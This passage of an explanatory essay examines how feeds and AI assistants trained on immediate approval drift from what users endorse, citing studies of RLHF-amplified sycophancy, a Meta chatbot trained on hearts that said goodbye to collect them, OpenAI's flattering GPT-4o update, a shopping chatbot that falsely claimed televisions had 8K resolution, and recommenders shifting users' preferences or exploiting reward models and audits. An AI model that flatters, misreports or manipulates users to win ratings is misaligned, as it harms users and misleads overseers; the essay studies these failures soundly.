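Each of these studies uses a different proxy for what people endorse. Allcott and colleagues use a plan made at least a day ahead, Milli and colleagues use a person's judgment of a single post, and Epstein and colleagues use a person's general sense of what matters in life.

A feed can meet one of these standards and fail another. Imagine a teacher who values caring for others above all, limits herself to 20 minutes of X a day, and uses it for football jokes. If she reads jokes for 20 minutes, she keeps to her limit and sees posts she would ask for more of, but few express the value she cares about most. If she reads them for an hour, she breaks her limit, though she may still want every post. If X filled her 20 minutes with appeals from children's charities, the feed would fit her values much better, but she might well say she didn't want it.

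The 31 percent, the 0.18 standard deviations and the correlation of −0.15 therefore measure different quantities, so comparing them cannot show whether Twitter's gap was larger or smaller than Facebook's, or whether X's has grown.

All three standards fall somewhat short of reflective endorsement, which requires accurate information and unhurried thought. The time limits probably come closest, because the people who set them could see how long they had been using each app and had weeks to change their minds. But a limit covers only the amount of use. People did rate particular posts, but they rated about twenty in a row, with nothing to make them think for long about any of them. The values questionnaire may prompt more thought, but it is far removed from actual choices about what to read, and people may overstate how much they value caring because it helps them think well of themselves.

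Researchers can also ask people what they would ideally want to see. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on such answers with recommendations based on what people actually wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual wants and enjoyed them more, but they felt their time was better spent with the ones based on their ideals. On this evidence, a company that moved its recommendations closer to what people endorse might see both clicks and enjoyment fall. That would be a change for the worse under a test for low enjoyment.

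### Mismatched but not hollow

A gap of any of these kinds shows that people's behaviour differs from their judgement, but not that the content is counterfeit. Someone may plan to put down a good novel at midnight and read until two, but that doesn't make the novel counterfeit. In the model's terms, the novel has both a high *p* and a high *v̄*.

Allcott and colleagues' data also contain gaps between behaviour and endorsement for real goods. Messaging was among the nine kinds of app that people most wanted to use less, even though many people keep up friendships that way. They may have wanted fewer interruptions, or less of a tiresome group chat, without thinking any less of their friends. People can also do less of something good than they endorse. Many participants said that they exercised too little, and an adult beginner may practise the piano less than she thinks she should.

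People can also fully endorse their engagement with a counterfeit. The man whose friends secretly despise him might set no limit on their group chat, ask for more messages like theirs, and see in them the loyalty he values most. He would meet all three standards. The studies would not have exposed the deception, because none of them told participants anything new about what they were looking at.

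## What happens when immediate approval is the training signal

Feeds learn mostly from what people do. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude also learn from ratings of their answers. A rating seems a better signal than a click because it expresses an opinion, but people usually give it right after reading the answer, before they have acted on it or found out whether it was right.

### From a rating to a trained assistant

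A chat assistant starts out as a language model that has learned to continue text. Its developers train it further on examples of good answers, and then on judgements of the answers it produces. In a common arrangement, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. The predicted probability that someone prefers the first answer is

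*P* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵈ),

where *d* is the first answer's score minus the second's.

The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read the new answers, so developers can train on far more of them than people could rate. Engineers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers now also add other rewards, such as one for code that passes its tests.

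Of the signals discussed so far, an immediate rating is the closest to liking. The user already has the answer, so the rating doesn't show whether they will feel an urge to come back. It is also too quick to count as reflective endorsement.

But a rating measures more than pleasure. A programmer may give a thumbs-up to a curt answer because the code works, which takes a minute to check. Someone who asks whether to leave their partner may not know for months whether the advice was good, so their immediate rating has to depend on how the answer reads and how it makes them feel.

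### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to flatter users, or to agree with them when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how ratings can increase it. In their idealised version of training, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

*p* × *e*ᵝʳ,

where *p* is the answer's probability before training, *r* is its score, and *β* is how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

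Suppose a user has made a mistake and, before training, the assistant is equally likely to agree with the user or correct the mistake. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time, its score will be about 0.41 higher. With *β* = 1, the trained assistant agrees 60 percent of the time. A higher *β* amplifies the raters' slight preference, so the assistant agrees 77 percent of the time with *β* = 3 and 98 percent with *β* = 10.

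Shapira and colleagues also checked how often real reward models score sycophantic answers above corrective ones. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. On those prompts, picking the top-scoring answer from a larger pool produced more sycophancy, and on the others it produced less.

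Training on ratings doesn't necessarily encourage flattery. On plain questions of fact, true answers scored higher more often than not. There is less reason to expect the same with personal advice, because raters can't look up the right answer.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as with thumbs-up buttons. An independent rater may notice a mistake that the user doesn't know they are making.

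*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) argues that sycophancy comes mostly from earlier training on ordinary text and example answers, rather than from ratings. The two accounts are compatible, since training on ratings can amplify a tendency that is already there. In the example above, an assistant that never agreed with mistakes would have produced no agreeing answers to reward. But if sycophancy starts earlier, better ratings alone may not get rid of it.

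### Training an assistant to collect hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a message to give it a heart, which Meta calls a "Love" reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about one message in a thousand gets this reaction, and that they trained a chatbot to get more of them.

Meta chose hearts, a measure of liking, partly because they predicted engagement. A 10-point rise in the percentage of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-ups.

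The reward model learned to estimate the probability that a user would give a response a heart. Its training data was a million responses, a tenth of which had hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions that differed only in how much the predicted hearts counted. Training also rewarded all three for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3), based on expert raters' judgements. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

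| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 responses | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both heart-trained versions tended to end conversations. They asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and one of them answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish.

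The extra goodbyes can explain only a few of the extra hearts. The version with the highest weight used "bye" in about 2,080 more responses per 100,000 than the original did. If each "bye" raised the chance of a heart from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, these responses would account for about two of the 28 extra hearts. Most of the gain probably came from the chatbot's more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

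The change in tone is harder to judge than a misplaced goodbye. A lonely person may be glad of a cheerful reply, and better off for it. But the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave the chatbot lower scores for rightly refusing requests. A cheerful answer could therefore score highly whether or not it was good. Han and colleagues did not measure whether users were better off.

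Training on engagement would be unlikely to teach a chatbot to end conversations early. So training on approval can change a chatbot in ways that training on engagement would not, even though Meta chose hearts partly because they predicted return visits.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

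The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher data. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not isolate the ratings' effect, so nobody outside it can tell how much of the problem the ratings caused.

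Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-ups, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the product. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and began to withdraw the update the following Monday.

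The user trial could hardly have caught this fault because it measured whether people were pleased, and a model that has learned to please people will score better by flattering them. The testers' doubts were more useful because the testers were judging the answers by a standard other than their own enjoyment.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It later added that it would block launches based on testers' judgements, even when user trials look good.

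OpenAI's August 2025 statement rejecting time spent as a measure of success also said that the company had changed how it used feedback. It wanted to know whether ChatGPT was useful over the long term, not only whether people liked an answer in the moment. It said that people spending less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. It also said that when someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think the question through instead of answering it, though someone who wanted a verdict might well give that response a thumbs-down.

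OpenAI's overall test was whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. This test is closer to endorsement than to liking, though the endorsement comes from the staff and not from the user. OpenAI did not explain how it would measure this.

### High ratings for disempowering conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation could disempower someone: giving them false beliefs, replacing their own value judgements, or leading them to act against their values. A transcript rarely shows what a person values or what they did next, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment.

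A small AI model first filtered out conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each count. Confirming someone's delusion about a government plot would be rated severe. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote people's romantic messages word for word and told them how many hours to wait before sending each one. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

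Anthropic estimates that severe cases occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. Roughly 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind.

Sharma and colleagues then classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. About 80 percent of the ratings were positive. The share was even higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and this held for all three kinds. People who click these buttons may not be typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Still, if these conversations had put people off, their ratings would probably have been lower.

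Some people expressed regret later in the same conversation. Typically they had sent a message Claude drafted to a partner, an ex or a relative, and then said things like "I regretted it instantly" or "it wasn't me". In the December sample, 0.018 percent of conversations contained signs that someone had acted against their own values. The true figure is probably higher, because people may regret a message without returning to tell Claude.

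Among the rated conversations, those with signs that people had acted on distorted advice or value judgements got fewer thumbs-ups than average. This looks like approval turning into regret, but the comparison is partly circular because the classifier counted expressions of regret among those signs. It also compares different conversations rather than one person's opinions before and after acting.

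People who adopted a false belief, and in many cases acted on it, gave more thumbs-ups than average. Most of them still held the belief. Collecting ratings later, as in hindsight training, might catch messages that people came to regret, but it would miss false beliefs that nobody has corrected.

### Do people want to be told what to do?

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used Claude to generate 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers, collected 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to choose the best answer from larger and larger pools. The share of disempowering answers among those chosen barely changed. Choosing answers this way did not reinforce the preference for disempowering answers that users' ratings suggest, but it did little to counteract it.

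In one of the prompts, an overwhelmed user has a report due at five and hasn't eaten by one o'clock. The user can't think straight and asks the AI to decide what they should do. In one answer, the AI tells them to eat immediately, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. In another, it gives much the same advice but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds more doable. The study's automated grader classed only the first answer as disempowering. The reward model scored the first answer 0.84 and the second −0.14.

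Nothing seems wrong with the first answer. A tired, hungry person asked for a decision about lunch and got a sensible one, which they would probably endorse the next day. Sharma and colleagues say the high ratings may expose a weakness in training on short-term preferences, but could also reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They don't consider deference harmful in itself, since patients, for example, reasonably treat doctors as authorities.

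Anthropic also reports that people generally sought these answers out, asking Claude what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted what it told them. This is some evidence that they wanted to defer, but Frankfurt's unwilling addict also seeks out a drug he wishes he didn't want. To find out whether people approve of their own wish to hand over a decision, researchers would have to ask them later. The answers could well differ between small decisions, such as what to have for lunch, and large ones, such as whether to divorce.

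### Three weeks with an agreeable AI

Sharma and colleagues could only observe conversations that people had chosen to have. In the longest experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of the same AI, or to no AI at all. People with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. These involved doubtful choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that automatic agreement could do some harm.

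The sycophantic version did best on the kinds of rating a company might collect after a chat, so a test for low enjoyment would not have detected a problem. People felt more understood by it, found it more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to follow its advice. Their sense that it understood them also grew over the three weeks, whereas a similar measure fell in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

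The benefits did not carry over into the rest of people's lives. Compared with users of the neutral version, they felt no better understood by other people, were no more intellectually humble, and did not differ in emotional well-being. They spent just as much time with others but were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

Ibrahim and colleagues think people were comparing their friends with the AI. Users of the neutral version felt better understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. For users of the sycophantic version, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for much of the drop in satisfaction. The drop was small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure rather than a main outcome, so the result needs to be replicated.

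The AI was instructed to agree with users whatever they thought, so its agreement was no sign that it had understood them. To that extent, their feeling of being understood was counterfeit. Someone could object that the AI had simply shown people how poorly their friends listened, but that would be a real discovery only if the AI had understood them better than their friends did.

In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions of the AI, without labels, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Training a single assistant on these choices would push it towards agreement for everyone, including the 45 percent who preferred a neutral or challenging one.

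## Whether an AI system could be trained on hindsight or endorsement instead

In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, people's immediate choices favoured an AI that brought them no lasting benefit. A company that wanted to avoid this could instead train its feed or assistant on how hard people will work for the product, how much they enjoy it over several weeks, whether they later regret it, whether they come back after a break, what they say they want, or what they approve of once they know the facts. These signals differ in how long they take to collect and how many users they could cover. A system could also raise its score on any of them without making anyone better off.

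### Effort and enjoyment

An effort task like the one in the TikTok experiments takes a single session, but each person must go through dozens of offers, and the researchers tested only a few hundred people. Brain scans cost more and take longer. A company could cover everyone by recording how fast people respond to notifications, but that would be another measure of engagement.

Even a perfect measure of wanting would be an odd target. If training penalised a companion chatbot whenever people wanted it more than they enjoyed it, the chatbot could close the gap by becoming more pleasant, but it would still be a counterfeit.

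Weekly enjoyment ratings would be easy to collect from a sample of users and would show when an AI's novelty had worn off, as it partly did with Kirk and colleagues' warm AI. But Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic AI would probably have passed this test, since people felt increasingly understood by it over three weeks.

The average rating can also rise because unhappy people leave. Suppose 50 users rate an app 80 out of 100 and another 50 rate it 40, for an average of 60. If half of the second group quit, the average rises to 67, although nobody enjoys the app more than before. Training a system on the average would reward it for driving those people away, so the company would have to keep collecting ratings from people who quit.

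### Regret with simulated hindsight

Regret is slower to collect because people have to live with a decision first. Predictions of regret from phone data were barely better than guessing for new users. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the wait by simulating what happens next. Someone talks to a chatbot and makes a decision, a language model simulates the outcome, and an evaluator rates the conversation only afterwards.

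They tried the method on chatbots that advise people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping version, a customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can buy one of three products or none. The chatbot can see a table of prices and features, but the customer has to ask. A customer who buys nothing gets a "true utility" of 0, and one who buys an unsuitable product gets −1. Otherwise, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. If the only suitable televisions cost $1,000 and $1,500, buying the more expensive one scores 0.67.

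During training, a large language model played the customer and the evaluator and simulated the outcomes, supplying 10,000 training examples for each kind of advice. Simulated customers of a small chatbot trained on immediate ratings were almost perfectly satisfied (0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1), but their average utility was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. In one example, this chatbot told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. A chatbot trained on hindsight correctly said that none did. Its customers were less satisfied (0.41), but their average utility was 0.18.

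Liang and colleagues then tested both methods on 200 people, using a different small chatbot. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
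| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the immediate ratings could not have told the two chatbots apart. The study is good evidence that hindsight can expose a false claim. But the researchers gave participants their shopping requirements and could check every outcome in a table. There is no such table for checking whether a year of evenings with a chatbot was good for someone.

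The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. When the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, average utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator never sees the conversation, so the chatbot cannot mislead it by talking. But a chatbot could still learn to steer people towards choices the simulator overrates. If the simulator always predicted that people feel less lonely after a month with a companion app, recommending one would score well whether or not the prediction was true.

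Hindsight also has to look far enough ahead. In Liang and colleagues' analysis, later outcomes count for less, with each period worth a fraction *γ* of the one before. If a simulation stops after *N* periods, the error in comparing two chatbots is at most

*γ*ᴺ⁺¹ × (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ)/(1 − *γ*),

where *r*ₘₐₓ and *r*ₘᵢₙ are the best and worst outcomes possible in one period. The part of this formula after the multiplication sign is the most that could be at stake over all time, so the simulation can miss up to a share *γ*ᴺ⁺¹ of it. Suppose a period is a week and *γ* is 0.9. Looking four weeks ahead can miss up to 59 percent of what is at stake, while looking a year ahead misses at most 0.4 percent. A month might be enough to judge a television but not a friendship.

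A recommender could also use expected regret to decide when to recommend nothing. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, simulate one that suggests an outing only if the expected regret is below a set tolerance. Regret here is the value of the person's best option minus the value of the recommended one. If a video app estimated that an hour of videos was worth 3 to someone and a phone call to a friend was worth 7, the expected regret of recommending the videos would be 4, and the app should probably recommend nothing. But the app would have to estimate the value of phone calls it has no data on, and its owner would profit if the estimates were too low.

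### Coming back after a break

Companies already record when each user comes back. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the timing of these returns to tell useful visits from compulsive ones.

They assume that a session can bring someone back in two ways. If it was moreish, the person is much more likely to return soon, but the effect fades quickly. If it was useful, the effect is weaker at first but lasts longer. After a single session, the rate of new visits at time *t* is

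*μ* + *A* × *m* × *e*⁻ᵐᵗ + *B* × *u* × *e*⁻ᵘᵗ,

where *μ* is the rate at which the person would visit anyway. *A* and *B* are the numbers of extra visits that moreishness and usefulness lead to, and *m* and *u* are how fast the two effects fade. In most of the simulations, *m* is 4 and *u* is 1. Suppose the unit of time is a day, and *A* and *B* are both 0.5. Just after the session, moreishness adds 2 visits a day to the rate and usefulness adds 0.5. A day later, moreishness adds only 0.04 and usefulness 0.18. A return after a day or more would then be much better evidence of usefulness than one after ten minutes.

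Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, enough data would reveal how moreish and how useful each person finds different content. In simulations, ranking items by estimated usefulness gave people the most useful sessions possible. Ranking by usefulness and moreishness combined, a stand-in for engagement, gave them little more than half as much usefulness when the two conflicted even slightly.

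No real users took part, and the method needs a lot of data. One simulation used about a million sessions to learn a single person's tastes, equivalent to opening an app ten times a day for 280 years. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from similar people. Their proof also assumes that what a platform shows someone doesn't depend on when they visited before, which is unlikely to hold for a feed that learns from each visit.

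A more serious problem is that compulsion may not fade within a day, and Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction. Allcott and colleagues' experiment suggests that phone habits last for weeks, and the method would wrongly count such a habit as a sign of usefulness.

A provider could also game the signal by rewarding daily streaks or sending messages in which a companion claims to miss its user. Even suggesting breaks could serve this purpose. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models people whose interest declines with heavy use, so that a platform can suggest breaks to keep them engaged.

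### Wishes in plain language

A platform can let people say what they want instead of inferring it. In *CTRL-Rec*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) built a recommender that accepts typed requests such as "Movies with inclement weather" or "Never recommend me war movies".

CTRL-Rec estimates how well each item fits a user's request and adds that estimate to the weighted sum that a recommender normally uses to rank items. A large language model could make these estimates, but it would have to judge every item for every new request, and a platform may have billions of items. Carroll and colleagues therefore had a language model make 220,000 such judgements and trained a faster model to imitate them. The faster model turns each item into a list of numbers in advance, so a new request takes only one language-model computation and some multiplication.

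Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, spent eight minutes looking for films with typed requests and filters, and eight minutes with filters alone. They felt more in control with requests (5.4 versus 4.4 out of 7) and were more satisfied with the recommendations (5.7 versus 4.9). They marked 16 percent of the recommended films as interesting with requests and 14 percent without them, a difference that could be due to chance. So a platform need not lose engagement by following users' stated wishes, at least among film enthusiasts. The participants judged the films before watching them, so the study doesn't show whether they would have been glad afterward that they had followed the recommendations.

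People also have to keep their wishes up to date. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that helps them do this while they watch. Users tell the extension what they want more of and what they want to avoid. When it can't determine whether a video fits a wish, it asks the user. If fewer than 6 percent of recent videos match a wish, it plays and likes matching videos in a background tab so that YouTube's algorithm recommends more of them. It can also insert videos into the feed and remove unwanted ones.

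Fifteen people used the extension for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Eight had the full version. The other seven had to open a separate page to change their wishes or realign the feed, and one of them forgot the system existed.

| | Full version | Separate page |
|---|---|---|
| Times each person refined a wish | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of videos that matched a wish to see more | 49% | 20% |
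| Share of watch time on matching videos | 59% | 21% |
| Feeling of control over the feed | 5.3 | 4.2 |

In both groups, the share of watch time was fairly close to the share of videos. This suggests that people mostly watched what the feed gave them, so changing the feed may do more than appealing to willpower. People with the full version also rated their time as better spent, but there were so few participants that the difference could be due to chance.

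Participants' wishes were mostly about topics, and few concerned pacing or compulsive use. A feed could therefore satisfy every wish and still keep someone awake until two in the morning. Compass also suggests new wishes based on what people have been watching. This is helpful in a research tool, but a platform that earned money from viewing time could use the same feature to get people to ask for whatever kept them watching. Video makers could also manipulate the feed by writing descriptions that match popular wishes.

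### Approval after reflection

A person needs facts and time to think before giving an informed endorsement. Each answer could take weeks and would take some effort, so a company could expect answers from only a small sample.

Alternatively, the AI system could judge what people would approve of. Anthropic's constitution for Claude takes this approach to reliance, using the standard that a person "would endorse" it "on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. Anthropic says the situation is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support.

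The standard is what a person would endorse, which doesn't require anyone to ask them, so Claude has to predict an answer that usually nobody will check. The constitution plays a large part in Claude's training, so endorsement enters the training as an instruction instead of as data. The instruction applies to every conversation without delay, but a wrong guess about what someone would endorse may go unnoticed.

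Some of Anthropic's guidance for Claude doesn't depend on what a particular user would say. It tells Claude to draw on what people have long understood about being good for someone, for example that flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation are corrosive, and that moralising is disrespectful. Anthropic also wants people to leave conversations with Claude feeling better off, but this is a much weaker standard than endorsement on reflection, and Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic AI would have met it.

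The table compares the six signals.

| Signal | What a company would record | How soon | For how many users | How a system could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting | Effort in a task, or brain activity | One session | Hundreds | Become more pleasant, so that the gap closes |
| Enjoyment over weeks | Repeated ratings | Weeks | A sample | Flatter people, or drive unhappy users away |
| Later regret | Ratings after the outcome | Weeks to years, or at once if simulated | A sample, or everyone if simulated | Steer people to choices the simulator overrates |
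| Return after a break | Times of visits | Days to weeks | Everyone | Build lasting habits, streaks and reminders |
| Stated wishes | Typed requests and answers to prompts | At once | Everyone willing to type | Suggest convenient wishes, or satisfy only their wording |
| Informed endorsement | A judgement after facts and time to think | Weeks | A small sample | Choose flattering facts, or change what people approve of |

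### A few answers for billions of conversations

By a rough estimate, delayed surveys would produce far less data than immediate feedback. Suppose an assistant has 500 million weekly users, as ChatGPT had in April 2025, and each has ten conversations a week. Every week the company asks one user in 1,000 whether they still approve of a conversation from a month earlier, and 2 percent of those people answer. The company would get 10,000 answers in a week when its users had 5 billion conversations. If each conversation had five replies and users gave a heart to one reply in 1,000, as at Meta, the company would collect 25 million hearts in the same week.

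Ten thousand answers would measure the overall approval rate to within about 1 percentage point. But if 1 percent of the conversations were about companionship, only 100 answers would concern it. If the company were testing two versions of the assistant, each would get 50 of those answers, and the company could easily miss a rise in disapproval from 20 to 30 percent.

In a year the company would collect 520,000 of these answers, about half as many examples as Meta used for its model of hearts. It could use them to train a reward model to predict, from a conversation alone, whether the person will approve of it a month later. The reward model could then score all 5 billion conversations a week, along with new replies that no user had seen.

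This would not tell the company anything more about its users. There would be nearly 10,000 weekly conversations for every survey answer, so any error in the answers would spread widely. People whose lives had got worse might have stopped using the assistant and never seen the survey. Transcripts don't show what users did afterwards, such as whether someone rang her sister. Barua and colleagues note that even surveys inside a feed are usually too sparse and too general to model what individual people want.

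### Improving a life or changing the person who judges it

Suppose the company solves these problems and trains its assistant to win the approval people give a month later. The assistant can get the same score by giving people something worth approving of or by changing them so that they approve of what they already get.

Feeds have a similar incentive. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them. A recommender that plans ahead to maximise engagement can therefore increase it by moving people towards those tastes. In the paper's simulation, such a recommender pushed its users' preferences towards a single point. One that considered only the next choice did the same to a lesser degree, though nobody had programmed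 either to manipulate users.

Carroll and colleagues measure such changes by comparing the preferences a person ends up with to the ones they would have had under "safe" conditions. In one version, the safe condition is a recommender that picks items at random. For each item the person chooses, the researchers subtract its value under the safe preferences from its value under the actual ones, then add up the differences. Suppose a companion chatbot's user comes to value each evening with it at 8, but would have valued the same evenings at 3 if nobody had optimised the chatbot. The difference is 5 an evening, or 150 over 30 evenings.

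By a score based on this measure, the planning recommender did 35 percent worse than the one that considered only the next choice, which did 40 percent worse than one that was penalised during training for changing people's preferences. The penalised recommender still generated engagement. So the penalty can work in a simulation where the researchers know how preferences change. For a real product, they would have to learn how preferences change from records of users' past choices, and the predictions might fail for a new kind of recommender.

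The penalty would also discourage some good changes. Netflix and Spotify helped Ellie House realise that she was bisexual. Random recommendations probably wouldn't have, so the measure might have counted her discovery as a harmful shift. A piano app that taught a beginner to love Bach would have the same problem. Carroll and colleagues accept that their approach will penalise some harmless systems, and they treat a large shift as a reason to investigate. That seems right, since the size of a change doesn't show whether it was for the better.

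*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes the general problem mathematically. Standard training theory scores everything an AI system does with one fixed reward function. In this paper, the system's actions can change the reward function, so the same action can score differently before and after the change. Suppose a woman would have rated a month of nightly conversations with a chatbot 2 out of 10 beforehand, but rates it 8 afterwards. Training on the 8 rewards whatever changed her mind, including manipulation, while training on the 2 gives no credit for anything she discovered that she liked. The paper argues that existing alignment methods may systematically reward questionable influence when reward functions can change this way.

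Simulated hindsight doesn't solve this problem. Liang and colleagues' theory treats people's preferences as fixed, which is reasonable when someone is buying a television. With hindsight, a customer can tell that the chatbot lied about the resolution, but not whether a chatbot has changed what she wants from her friends.

The easier it is to win approval by changing people's standards rather than by benefiting them, the worse approval becomes as a training signal. Suppose a company tests many versions of a companion chatbot and keeps the one with the highest approval. Each version's score is the sum of its real benefit and its effect on people's standards, which vary independently along bell curves. If the two have the same standard deviation, on average half of the winning version's lead over a typical version will be real benefit. If the standard deviation of the effect on standards is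 three times as large, real benefit will make up only a tenth of the lead on average.

Benefit still rises in this example, but more slowly than the score. It can also fall if whatever wins approval does harm. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but drove utility below zero. Informed endorsement should be more robust than immediate ratings, because it is presumably harder to change what someone approves of after a month and with full information than to please them for a minute. But companies can optimise for a long time, and they may still manage to change what people endorse.

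### Testing the safeguards

One safeguard is to collect judgements away from the system. For example, an independent survey firm could phone people after a week without the app. The chatbot could not then ask for a good rating at the end of a warm conversation, and the mood from that conversation would have passed. But a week's break might not undo lasting changes in people, such as the greater interest in AI companionship that Kirk and colleagues found. The break might even distort their answers, since some people would miss the app only because they had got used to it.

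A company could instead ask people whom the system has not had a chance to change. It could randomly assign some users to an ordinary version, show them what a month with the optimised version involves, and ask whether they would approve of it for themselves. This applies Carroll and colleagues' idea of a safe comparison. But these people would know less about what using the optimised version is like, and might dismiss something they would have come to value for good reasons.

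Full disclosure before judging works well when people lack a checkable fact, as Liang and colleagues' shoppers did. A companion chatbot's provider could similarly tell users how people in trials had fared. But if the chatbot wrote the disclosure and then trained on users' approval, it would learn to write reassuring disclosures. The facts would have to come from a source that gains nothing from the user's judgment, much as Liang and colleagues' simulator is never given the conversation. Disclosure also can't restore users' standards once the product has lowered them.

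A company could also reserve some surveys for auditing the system and never train on them. If the reward model predicted that 90 percent of users would approve and only 75 percent of those in the audit did, the system would probably have learned to exploit the reward model. Held-out surveys are the best protection against this, but they gradually lose their value if the company keeps using them to choose between versions. Suppose it tests 20 versions, each of which 80 percent of people would approve of, and gets 100 audit answers for each. By luck alone, the best version will typically score about 87 percent. A company that launches that version has in effect optimised for the audit, even though no audit answers entered the training data. It would need a fresh survey to find out that the true figure was still 80 percent.

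An audit that measured only approval would also miss any change in the users themselves. If the system had lowered their standards, the reward model might predict their approval perfectly. The audit should therefore also measure how much students remember without help, how people sleep and how often they see their friends, and compare the results with those of a randomly chosen group using the ordinary version. If users of the optimised version approved of it more but did no better on any of these measures, the company would have reason to suspect that the system had changed their standards without improving their lives.
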